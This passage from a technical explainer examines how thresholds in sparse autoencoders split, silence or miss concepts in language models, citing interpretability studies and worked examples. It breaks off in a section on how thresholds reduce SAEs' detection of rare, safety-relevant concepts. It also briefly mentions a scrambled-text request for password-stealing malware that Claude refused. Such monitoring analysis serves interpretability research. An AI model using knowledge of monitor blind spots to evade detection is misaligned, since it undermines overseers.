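*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* avoided this problem by making the model's own units binary. The researchers trained language models in which most connections are zero, then replaced each unit's value with the closer of two numbers. Some understandable units did not fit this scheme. One unit in a circuit for counting brackets had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A single threshold could separate lists from other text, or nested lists from everything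 else, but not both. The values of other units grew continuously through the text, which helped the model attend to recent words.

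## What happens when a threshold cuts a graded concept?

A latent with a single threshold is active on only part of a graded concept's range. An SAE needs more latents to represent the rest, each active on its own part, an arrangement researchers call tiling. The number of latents depends on the thresholds as well as the concept. When one of these latents outputs zero, the concept may still be present with a different value.

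### Concepts that lie on curves

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sets of prompts that differed in one value, such as "They are 40 years old" with 99 different ages. Similar values produced similar activation vectors. The vectors for temperatures and for ages formed a line, those for days of the week a circle, those for years a helix and those for colours a curved surface. Researchers call such a shape a manifold.

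Bhalla and colleagues also moved the activation vector in small steps from one average position to the next. As it moved along the temperature line, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the same model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activation vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved an activation vector along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order, whereas moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. They also searched for vectors that would produce the natural sequence of answers, and the vectors they found followed the curve.

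Distances along the curve also matched differences in the model's answers better than straight-line distances did:

| Concept | Correlation with distance along the curve | Correlation with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for numbers that follow a bell curve. Shifting the predicted mean from 300 to 500 along a straight line made the prediction much more spread out, while following the curved path kept the prediction's shape.

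These experiments show that the model produces sensible outputs from intermediate vectors, but they don't always show that such vectors occur in ordinary use. No question has an answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the researchers constructed that part of the curve themselves. Temperature is a better example of a graded concept, because prompts can include every degree. The straight-line results also suggest another explanation for some of the sudden jumps in the previous section, because a path that leaves the curve can change the output abruptly even if no single concept is all-or-nothing.

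### One circle, many features

Suppose that a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. If a latent's direction has length 1 and points at 6 a.m., a time at an angle φ from 6 a.m. gives a pre-activation of cos φ. The latent is active when cos φ > θ, so it covers an arc of:

2 · arccos(θ)

| Threshold θ | Arc covered by one latent | Latents needed to cover the circle | Outputs when active |
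|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 133° | 3 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 74° | 5 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 36° | 10 | 0.95 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 16° | 23 | 0.99 to 1 |

A researcher would find five features, each covering about five hours, with a threshold of 0.8, and ten, each covering about two and a half hours, with a threshold of 0.95. Both sets of features describe the same circle, and labels such as "early morning" would fit the latents well. A higher threshold also makes the output more nearly binary (last column), although the concept is equally continuous in every row.

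The sparsity penalty can favour the longer list. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reproduce the circle exactly if their thresholds are zero. But nearly every point then activates two latents. With λ = 0.2, the comparison is:

| Arrangement | Active latents | Average squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four latents along the axes, threshold 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
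| Ten latents around the circle, threshold 0.95 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Better thresholds would lower the four latents' loss only to 0.32. Training can therefore produce ten narrow latents instead of four that describe the circle perfectly.

The example assumes that the time of day always has the same strength. If the strength doubles, every pre-activation doubles, and a latent with a threshold of 0.95 covers 123° instead of 36°. If the strength falls to 0.9, none of the ten latents is active at any time of day. Whether a latent is on therefore depends on both the concept's value and its strength.

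### The shapes each design can detect

A JumpReLU latent is active wherever w · x + b > θ. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

A single threshold cannot isolate a middle value when the values lie on a straight line. If a model places cold, mild and hot at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, any half-space that includes mild also includes cold or hot. If the line bends so that both ends drop below the middle, a half-space can include mild alone. The narrow latents in the circle example are possible because a flat boundary can likewise cut off a piece of a curve.

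TopK latents have differently shaped active regions. If we ignore the encoder constants, doubling an activation vector doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged. Whether a latent is active then depends only on the vector's direction, so its region is a set of wedges that meet at the origin. TopK therefore can't separate two concepts that lie in the same direction at different strengths, though it can separate concepts by angle.

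Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin, where a flat boundary could isolate them, and others closer in, where it could not. The best JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. A latent would score 0.5 if it fired on every point in the cluster but only a third of the points it fired on belonged there. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. An SAE that measures distances to learned points scored 1 on both.

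A separate test used five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. For instance, the 6-dimensional cluster needed a k of 8. JumpReLU did better because it could activate more latents for the more complex clusters.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a plain-language summary by the same researchers, says that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the shapes its design allows. This claim is stronger than their result. The JumpReLU latents did activate for the inner cluster, but also for other clusters. The F1 test scores one latent at a time, so a combination of latents might still identify the inner cluster. The clusters also never overlapped, whereas a real activation vector usually contains many concepts at once.

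Hindupur and colleagues found some evidence in trained networks too. They trained small Transformers on an artificial grammar, then trained SAEs on the Transformers' activations. JumpReLU latents detected parts of speech less accurately than the distance-based SAE did, and the best L0 differed between parts of speech. This fits the earlier finding that one sparsity setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

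### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents represents every point, and their strengths change smoothly along the manifold.
- **Shattering:** different latents are active on different parts, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many latents overlap, and no small group is enough to represent the whole manifold.

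In the circle example, the four latents along the axes capture the circle, while the ten narrow latents shatter it. The researchers define capture as using at most one latent per dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold, which means at most two for a circle. In practice, a circle centred on the origin needs more because latents cannot output negative numbers.

Capture is provably possible when the decoder contains the right directions, these overlap little, and the reconstruction error is low. For a circle, the overlap between any two directions must be below 1/3. The proof uses an idealised encoder that searches for the best latents one at a time, whereas a real SAE computes all its pre-activations in one step. It therefore shows that a decoder can support capture, but not that training will produce it.

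To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each 128-dimensional vector combined four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at values of k from 3 to 25. At low k, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and each manifold was split across several groups of latents. At intermediate k, compact groups captured the manifolds. At high k, redundant latents became active and diluted the representation.

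The exact value of the best k is less clear. The capture score peaked near k = 4, but the manifolds occupied 2.6 dimensions on average, so fully representing four of them should take about ten active latents. Another measure, based on which latents were active together, showed the clearest groups at k between 8 and 16, which fits this estimate better.

The researchers trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, as well as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller groups of latents inside larger ones. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, most useful first, and measured how much of the manifold the group could reconstruct. This score kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the manifold's dimensions, then levelled off. The researchers concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds rather than capture them.

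This result averages over manifolds and SAE designs, so it does not show whether JumpReLU thresholds cause more or less dilution than the alternatives. The circle experiments below show that ReLU SAEs also tile manifolds, so tiling does not require a hard threshold.

Some latents were active on several separate stretches of a manifold. On the years helix, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years. A label such as "years ending in 7" could accurately describe one of these latents without indicating that it is part of a representation of dates.

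### Finding the latents that belong together

If several latents tile one concept, researchers need to find the whole group, and comparing decoder directions is not enough to do this. For example, when a concept's values lie on a circle, the latents for opposite values point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1 even though they belong together.

Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of activity instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i was active and −1 when it was not, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

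p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after controlling for all the other latents. Within a group, capture should produce positive values, shattering should produce negative values, and dilution should produce a mixture. Strong values of either sign can therefore indicate that two latents belong to the same concept.

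The researchers compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often latents activate together separated the three groups best, while decoder similarity failed. Applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, plus an unexpected one that tracked measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The test on nine latents was small. Bhalla and colleagues also call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution" because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

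Tiling can also explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents. Five latents with a threshold of 0.8 cover the circle equally well if you rotate them all by 36°. Each rotated latent has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with its nearest original, enough to count as a match under the 0.7 rule that Gerasimov and colleagues used, even though the two latents share only half of their range. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions differed considerably between SAEs, but the combined activity of the latents described each manifold in much the same way.

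### Latents spent on common concepts

Tiling could also use up latents that an SAE needs for other concepts. Suppose a curve appears in 10% of activation vectors. If one more latent for the curve lowers the error on those vectors by 0.001, the average loss falls by 0.0001. A new latent for a concept that appears with strength 1 in one of every 100,000 vectors can lower the average loss by at most 0.00001. Training would therefore tend to divide the common curve more finely.

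Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this concern into a model of how an SAE divides its latents between features. They assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows as:

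N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with 100 times as many latents learns only 25 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points spread evenly over artificial spheres. Spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. However, when the points also varied in strength, both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, which is enough to point both ways along each axis. The circle example suggests this is because a threshold that gives neat tiles at one strength gives wide overlaps or gaps at another. The researchers considered varying strength more realistic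 and said this result was probably the strongest argument against their concern.

Their estimate of α is doubtful. They measured how quickly latent frequencies fall in two Gemma Scope SAEs, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took α to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own formula the slope equals −(1+α), which would make α negative. They also acknowledged that latent frequencies may not reflect the frequencies of the underlying features.

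Two observations on trained models also count against extreme tiling. If thousands of latents divided up one curve, many pairs of decoder directions would be nearly identical, but Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that latents in dictionaries of different sizes covered very similar ranges of one curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although some latents split according to a second variable. Current evidence therefore supports moderate dilution, but not the extreme case in the simulation.

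### How many on/off units a continuous quantity needs

*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant et al., 2026) studies how much must be stored about an input to answer any yes-or-no question from a fixed family. In the simplest case, the input is a number and the questions have the form "Is it at most a?".

With t thresholds, you can cut the line into t + 1 intervals. Suppose that the number is spread evenly over its range and you know only which interval contains it. The hardest question has its cut-off in the middle of an interval, and your best guess is then wrong for half of that interval. To keep the error at or below ε, no interval can contain more than 2ε of the probability. This gives:

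| Allowed error | Thresholds needed | Bits needed to name the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 99 | 7 |
| 0.05% | 999 | 10 |

The number of thresholds grows in proportion to 1/ε, but the amount of information grows only as log(1/ε), because the thresholds are highly redundant. A number above 0.7 is also above 0.3, so nine thresholds produce only ten of the 512 possible on/off patterns. Counting on/off features can therefore greatly overstate how much a model represents about a continuous quantity.

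The paper proves a similar result for more complicated families of questions. The number of bits is at most proportional to d* · log(1/ε), where d* is the largest number of questions whose answers can occur in every combination.

These numbers apply to units that show only whether a value is above a cut-off. An active SAE latent also has a strength, so a group of latents can do better. Different latents can also encode different parts of a value, as on the years helix, where about twenty latents for decades and ten for last digits would be enough to identify any of 199 years.

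### What a tiled code keeps

A concept can be cut into pieces without losing information. Lowering the thresholds of ten evenly spaced latents on the circle to 0.8 makes neighbouring arcs overlap. A point at 10° then activates the latent at 0° with an output of 0.985 and the latent at 36° with an output of 0.899. Only one angle between the two latents gives this ratio of outputs, so the outputs identify the point exactly, even if its strength is unknown.

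With a threshold of 0.95, only the latent at 0° is active. Its output is still 0.985, but a point at −10° or a stronger point farther from 0° would produce the same output. Raising the threshold can therefore remove information as well as divide it among more latents.

Gurnee and colleagues found a tiled code of the more informative kind when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. They used a relative of the SAE with 10 million latents, ten of which tracked the number of characters since the last line break. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another at about 45 to 65. Two or three were usually active at once, and together they closely reproduced the model's curve for all 150 possible counts, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions.

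The model used this curve, which lay in a six-dimensional subspace of its activations. When the researchers replaced the count in that subspace with a different one, the model broke the line in a different place. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The list of latents is correct, but it has a "complexity tax" because it splits one quantity into many pieces and interactions.

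Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that an SAE with good reconstructions must preserve the manifold's shape, so the question is whether it organises that shape usefully. This argument depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. Most of their Llama SAEs explained between 84% and 89% of the variance, so a weak or finely detailed curve could be partly missing.

When the reconstruction is good, the main mistake is to treat each latent as a separate concept. The line-break latents puzzled Gurnee and colleagues until they tested them on texts with known line lengths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, found that automatic labels for single latents often missed their role in counting. If the latent for 35 to 55 characters outputs zero, the line may be shorter or longer. You would have to check all ten latents to conclude that the SAE had detected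 no character count.

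## When a concept is present but its feature is silent, is the threshold to blame?

The threshold is to blame only if the model represents the concept at that token, a latent's direction picks it up, and the pre-activation falls short of the cut-off. A latent can also be silent because the SAE never learned the concept, because another latent fires for it instead, or because the model does not represent the concept there. Experiments show that latents are often silent when the concept they seem to represent is in the text. The two largest experiments did not measure how far below the threshold the silent latents were, so their results don't show how often the threshold was responsible.

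### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves different evidence:

| Why the latent is silent | What you would expect to find | Would a lower threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| No latent represents the concept | A supervised probe detects the concept, but no latent follows it | No |
| Another latent has taken over | A more specific latent is active instead | Rarely |
| The model does not represent the concept at that token | A probe fails there too, but may work at another token or layer | No |
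| The signal is under the threshold | The pre-activation rises when the concept is present, but not far enough | Yes, with more false positives |

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also lose its place to stronger ones, as described earlier.

Reconstruction error can contain both concepts that have no latent and concepts whose latents fell short of their thresholds, so it can't be used to distinguish these two causes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request to write password-stealing malware even when the request has scrambled letters and odd capitals. When Anthropic researchers traced this refusal, nearly everything they found on the scrambled words was reconstruction error, which could have come from either cause.

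Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for DNA sequences that may illustrate the third cause. It sometimes stayed off for the first few tokens of a sequence. A token such as "CAT" can occur in DNA or in ordinary text, so the model may need to read further before it can recognise the sequence as DNA. Someone who labels the whole string as DNA would count these early tokens as misses, although the latent may correctly reflect the model's state.

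### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the second cause feature absorption in 2024. It occurs when one concept is a special case of another. For example, a latent for mathematics may fail to activate on algebra because an algebra latent activates instead.

To see why training favours this, suppose that maths has the direction (1, 0) and algebra the direction (0, 1), both always at strength 1. An algebra text contains both concepts, so its vector is (1, 1). Any other maths text is (1, 0). Ignoring the rule that fixes decoder lengths, two different SAEs can reconstruct these texts perfectly:

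| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Maths latent: encoder, decoder | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, −1), (1, 0) |
| Algebra latent: encoder, decoder | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Active on other maths texts | Maths | Maths |
| Active on algebra texts | Maths and algebra | Algebra only |

The absorbing SAE uses one fewer latent on every algebra text, which lowers its sparsity penalty by λ each time. That penalty causes the silence here, and a plain ReLU SAE can develop the same pattern.

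Absorption can also look like a threshold problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the maths latent's encoder is (1, −0.6). An algebra text then gives the latent a pre-activation of 0.4, just under the threshold, even though maths is present at full strength. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would turn the latent on, but the reconstruction would become (1.4, 1), because the algebra latent already supplies the maths component. A pre-activation just below the threshold therefore does not by itself show that the threshold cut off a weak concept.

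Matryoshka SAEs are one response to absorption. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, and each group is trained to reconstruct the activation vector on its own. The smallest group has too few latents to include a separate one for algebra, so its maths latent has to cover algebra too.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a related pattern they call feature sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but each is active in a different context. In a TopK SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessive words such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. On prompts where both latents were off, adding either one's decoder direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. If you monitored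 only the first latent, you would miss the cases the second covers.

Across many SAEs, they examined pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In 21.5% of the pairs, the two latents were active at largely separate positions, as in sharding. In 15.3%, one latent's positions fell largely within the other's, which they consider compatible with absorption. These figures do not measure how common each pattern is. The absorbing latents in the maths example are never active together, and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so they would look like sharding by this test.

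Splitting of this kind also occurs in much larger dictionaries. Anthropic researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew.

### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues tested how many of a noun's latents stay active when an adjective is added, as in "yellow shovel". They took 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each, put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …", and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. They used SAEs for five Gemma 3 models, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

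Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the bare noun turned off. The loss usually grew with depth and reached about 50% in the deeper layers after a single adjective. Five adjectives raised it by roughly another 20 percentage points, but the first adjective had the largest effect.

Some of these losses are probably correct. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", and a latent that responds to this position should turn off when an adjective comes between them. This might also explain why the first adjective matters most. The experiment counts the loss of such a latent the same way as the loss of one that represents shovels.

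The researchers next checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the model by applying each layer's SAE to the activation vectors from all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest of the Gemma models, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. The share was lower for latents lost in the early and late layers. The model may therefore have used the information and then stopped representing it at that position, in which case the latents would be correctly inactive. The check is only approximate because an SAE's directions and thresholds may not suit a layer it was not trained on.

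For the lost latents that had been active earlier, they also looked at the pre-activation on the noun. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% were "near zero" and only a few were clearly negative. It would be easy to conclude that most lost latents had fallen just below their thresholds, but the near-zero band ran from −θ to θ. With a threshold of 3, very different changes get the same label:

| Pre-activation on the bare noun | Pre-activation after the adjective | Category | What changed |
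|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.9 | Near zero | A slight drop crossed the threshold |
| 9 | 2.9 | Near zero | Most of the signal disappeared |
| 9 | 0 | Near zero | All of the signal disappeared |
| 9 | −2.9 | Near zero | The signal reversed |
| 9 | −3.5 | Negative | The signal reversed |

The threshold is the main reason for the loss only in the first row. An inactive JumpReLU latent can never have a pre-activation above θ, so the 80% figure means only that four in five lost latents were not below −θ. Many latents unrelated to shovels might also fall between −θ and θ. The result does show that strong suppression is uncommon in this model. You would need to compare each latent's pre-activation before and after each adjective with its own threshold to show that the threshold is to blame.

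The pattern also differed between models, partly because their SAEs use different activation functions. For SAEs without a learned threshold, the researchers set the band at −0.1 to 0.1. Almost all the lost latents in Mistral-7B were below it. The Mistral SAEs use ReLU, so an inactive latent has a pre-activation of zero or less, and even a value of −0.2 is below the band. In GPT-2, neither the band nor the range below it contained a large share of the lost latents. GPT-2's SAEs use TopK, so the remaining latents may have had pre-activations above 0.1 but lost their places to stronger ones.

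Bolik and colleagues doubted that absorption was the main cause. Their Gemma SAEs were trained with the Matryoshka method, yet the losses followed broadly the same trends as in the other SAEs. This is weak evidence, because the other SAEs were trained on different language models and the Matryoshka method may reduce absorption without removing it.

One test of interference added up to 2,000 random decoder directions to a noun's activation vector, with their sum scaled to the length of the original vector. In Gemma, this turned off a share of latents similar to that lost when an adjective was added in some early and middle layers, but it did not reproduce the rise in losses with depth. One adjective probably changes the vector much less than this, so the test shows that interference can turn latents off, but not how often it does so in ordinary text.

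An SAE can avoid these losses. On artificial data with known features, the first feature's latents usually stayed on when a second feature was added, provided that the SAE had enough latents. But those features were independent and had a strength of exactly 1 when present. Real concepts that vary in strength would leave more latents close to the threshold.

In another of their experiments, the threshold was not the main problem. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and a list of active latents might lose such gradations. The overlap between the latents active on "bird" and those active on each example was almost unrelated to human ratings, but comparisons of the full activation vectors, with no cut-off, were also nearly unrelated to them.

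### Texts that should activate a latent but don't

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured missed cases without defining each concept. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, including the ten strongest available examples. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it.

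They did not use a written description of the latent, because an inaccurate one could produce texts that wouldn't be expected to activate it. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with one million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning and still fail to activate on many of the texts that fit it.

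People then compared some of the texts with each latent's original examples, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. As far as human readers could tell, poor imitation therefore did not cause most of the misses.

The results for different SAEs point to more than one cause:

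- **Width.** Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Absorption could explain this, since a wider SAE has more specific latents to take over from general ones. But Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they grew.
- **L0.** At a given width, SAEs that activated more latents per token were slightly more sensitive. We would expect this if lower cut-offs let weaker signals through. However, the test does not count false positives, and a latent that was active on every text would get a perfect score.
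- **Activation function.** Plain ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on Pythia-160M. Poor sensitivity therefore does not require a jump in the output. A ReLU latent still has a cut-off, though, which its encoder constant sets.

Tian and colleagues did not examine pre-activations, so their misses could include absorbed concepts as well as signals just under the threshold. Recording the pre-activation for each missed text and checking which other latents were active would help separate the two.

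Their averages may also be too favourable. They excluded latents with fewer than 15 usable examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stayed off on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents sampled from the million-latent SAEs. Most of the examples were strong, so the generated texts probably expressed the concept strongly too. The study therefore provides little evidence about rare or faint concepts, for which a threshold is most likely to matter.

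Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed the same problem a year earlier. In an August 2024 update, they reported that a latent for flowers might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. They suggested that either the latent did not match the concept precisely or their label for it was too broad. If the label is too broad and the latent represents only roses, for example, it should be inactive on tulips.

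### What weak activations mean

A threshold is justified if weak activations carry little information about the concept, and early evidence partly supports this. Bricken and colleagues studied a ReLU latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounted for 81% of all tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those with an activation above 5, but only 25% of those that barely activated it.

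Three out of four of the weakest activations were therefore false positives. But even a barely active latent raised the probability of Arabic script about 190-fold, from 0.13% to 25%. A cut-off at 5 would make a positive result much more reliable but would also discard this evidence. Whether the cut-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Weak activations can be less specific even if the concept has a clear direction in the model. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a latent might point at a slight angle to the feature it should have learned. Suppose a latent's direction is 0.98 × (Arabic) + 0.2 × (Hebrew), where the two directions are perpendicular. Arabic at strength 5 gives a pre-activation of 4.9, while Hebrew at the same strength gives 1. All the strong activations would be Arabic, but the weak ones would mix faint Arabic with strong Hebrew.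 A threshold of 2 would remove the Hebrew and also any Arabic weaker than about 2.

Some weak activations that look like errors are correct. The researchers compared the DNA latent with a simple test for strings made up of the letters A, T, C and G, and the two often disagreed when the latent was weakly active. In all but two of the disagreements the researchers showed, the latent had detected DNA that the test missed, such as a sequence with spaces in it. A latent's weak activations can therefore look less specific than they are if the test used to label the text is too narrow.

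Weak activations cause more trouble when people name a latent after its strongest examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet on these grounds, because the latent was irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it was active. One suggestion in the discussion of that post was to treat each latent as active only above about 50% of its maximum activation.

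That rule would make the label more accurate, but it depends on a single extreme value. If a latent usually activates at 15 on relevant texts and once reached 40, a cut-off at 20 would hide most of them. Another objection in the discussion concerned circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes its output. Suppose a later feature adds the bridge latent to a latent for positive sentiment. If you understand the bridge latent only when it is strong, you cannot explain what the later feature does when both inputs are weak.

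### Do weak activations only patch errors?

A stronger defence of the threshold is that many weak activations do not represent any concept. An SAE can activate a latent just because its direction happens to overlap with the reconstruction error, so that activating it reduces the error.

Suppose the other latents leave an error of length 5, and an unrelated latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. Activating the latent at 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 reduces the squared error by 1.5² = 2.25. If the penalty λ is 4, this reduction is smaller than the penalty, so the ideal threshold of 2 keeps the latent off. Without a threshold, a researcher might see the latent at 1.5 and infer that its concept was faintly present.

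But a real concept at strength 1.5 would also reduce the squared error by 2.25, and the same threshold would remove it. The loss measures only how much each signal improves the reconstruction, so it can't reward the real concept while penalising the patch. The defence is therefore a reason to have some cut-off, but not evidence that most signals below it are patches.

The model's behaviour could help decide this. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The effect was smaller at about half the latent's maximum activation than near the maximum, but it was still present, so activations well below the maximum also helped the model predict Arabic text. The comparison did not isolate the barely active range, where only a quarter of the tokens were Arabic.

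They also argued that strong activations matter most, because in their one-layer model a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to how strongly it activates. When they weighted each activation by its strength, most of the Arabic latent's total came from Arabic text. This is reassuring for explaining the model's average behaviour, but less so for detecting a concept in one particular text, where a single weak activation may be the only evidence.

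SAEs that remove weak activations seem easier to interpret. Conerly and colleagues compared standard ReLU SAEs with several newer designs, some of which remove weak activations. In one test, Claude saw a latent's strongest examples and had to pick which of two nearly identical sentences activated it. In another, Claude had to decide which of two latents a text would activate more. The newer designs did better than the standard SAE at the same reconstruction error, but scored about the same as each other. Several of them also correct shrinkage, so the improvement may not come from removing weak activations alone.

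Zhang and Wang tested whether the strength of an activation has a meaning that a description can capture. For each latent, they divided texts into low, medium and high activation, then asked a language model to rank one text from each group using only a written description of the latent. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked all three correctly a little over 60% of the time, compared with one time in six for random guessing.

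This suggests that activation strength often follows the concept and is not just noise above a cut-off. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the groups covered all inputs and "low" may include texts on which the latent was off. If the language model always recognised those texts, it could get the full order right half the time by guessing the order of the other two. A score of just over 60% would then be only modest evidence that it could tell medium from high.

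Their results also show that a latent's large contribution to the code does not guarantee that its meaning is clear. They ranked latents by their average share of the total activation on a token. The top quarter had a ranking score of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest, though the difference was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs. This comparison is between different latents, so it does not contradict the Arabic result, which compares weak and strong activations of the *same* latent.

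Weak activations are therefore less reliable than strong ones, but the evidence does not support treating them as uninformative. A threshold is a reasonable way to get a short list of clear features, but a poor basis for concluding that a concept is absent, especially if a faint signal would justify a closer look.

### When a feature's silence affects the answer

Sometimes a feature is silent because the model has suppressed it, and that suppression helps determine the model's answer. Circuit tracing, a method developed at Anthropic, can miss these cases. It replaces parts of the model with sparse features and graphs how the features active on a prompt influence each other and the output. It leaves out inactive features to keep the graph manageable, since the dictionary has tens of millions.

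Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer a question. Features for familiar people and things suppress them. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features turn off, which helps to explain why the model answers. The standard graph for that prompt doesn't show these inactive features.

The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin but not for Jordan, which showed them which silent features to investigate. This comparison works when you already have a suitable second prompt. They also proposed removing active features one at a time to see which silent ones turn on.

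Keeping the pre-activations would show how far each silent feature is below its threshold. A feature 0.1 below and one 10 below both output zero, but only the first would turn on after a small change. A list of features just under their thresholds would still leave out any that the model had strongly suppressed, and those may be the ones that explain its answer.

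## What does a hard threshold do to the detection of rare and safety-relevant concepts?

A hard threshold can make a latent miss most occurrences of a rare concept, even when the model represents that concept clearly. Training tunes the threshold for the best reconstruction, regardless of how much harm a miss could cause. SAE latents have usually detected safety-relevant concepts less well than simple supervised classifiers. The comparisons so far do not show how much of this shortfall comes from thresholds, because latents can also be missing, too specific or active for the wrong reasons.

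### A clear signal that the latent mostly misses

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 4 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. This is a strong signal, because a random token with the concept has a higher pre-activation than a random token without it 99.8% of the time.

In the earlier analysis of JumpReLU training, the threshold settled where θ²(2q − 1) = λ. Here q is the share of tokens at the threshold that really contain the concept. If the concept appears on a share p of all tokens, the two normal distributions give:

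q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) · e^(4θ − 8)

With λ = 1, solving the two equations together gives:

| Frequency of the concept | Threshold | Share of occurrences detected (recall) | False alarms per million tokens without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
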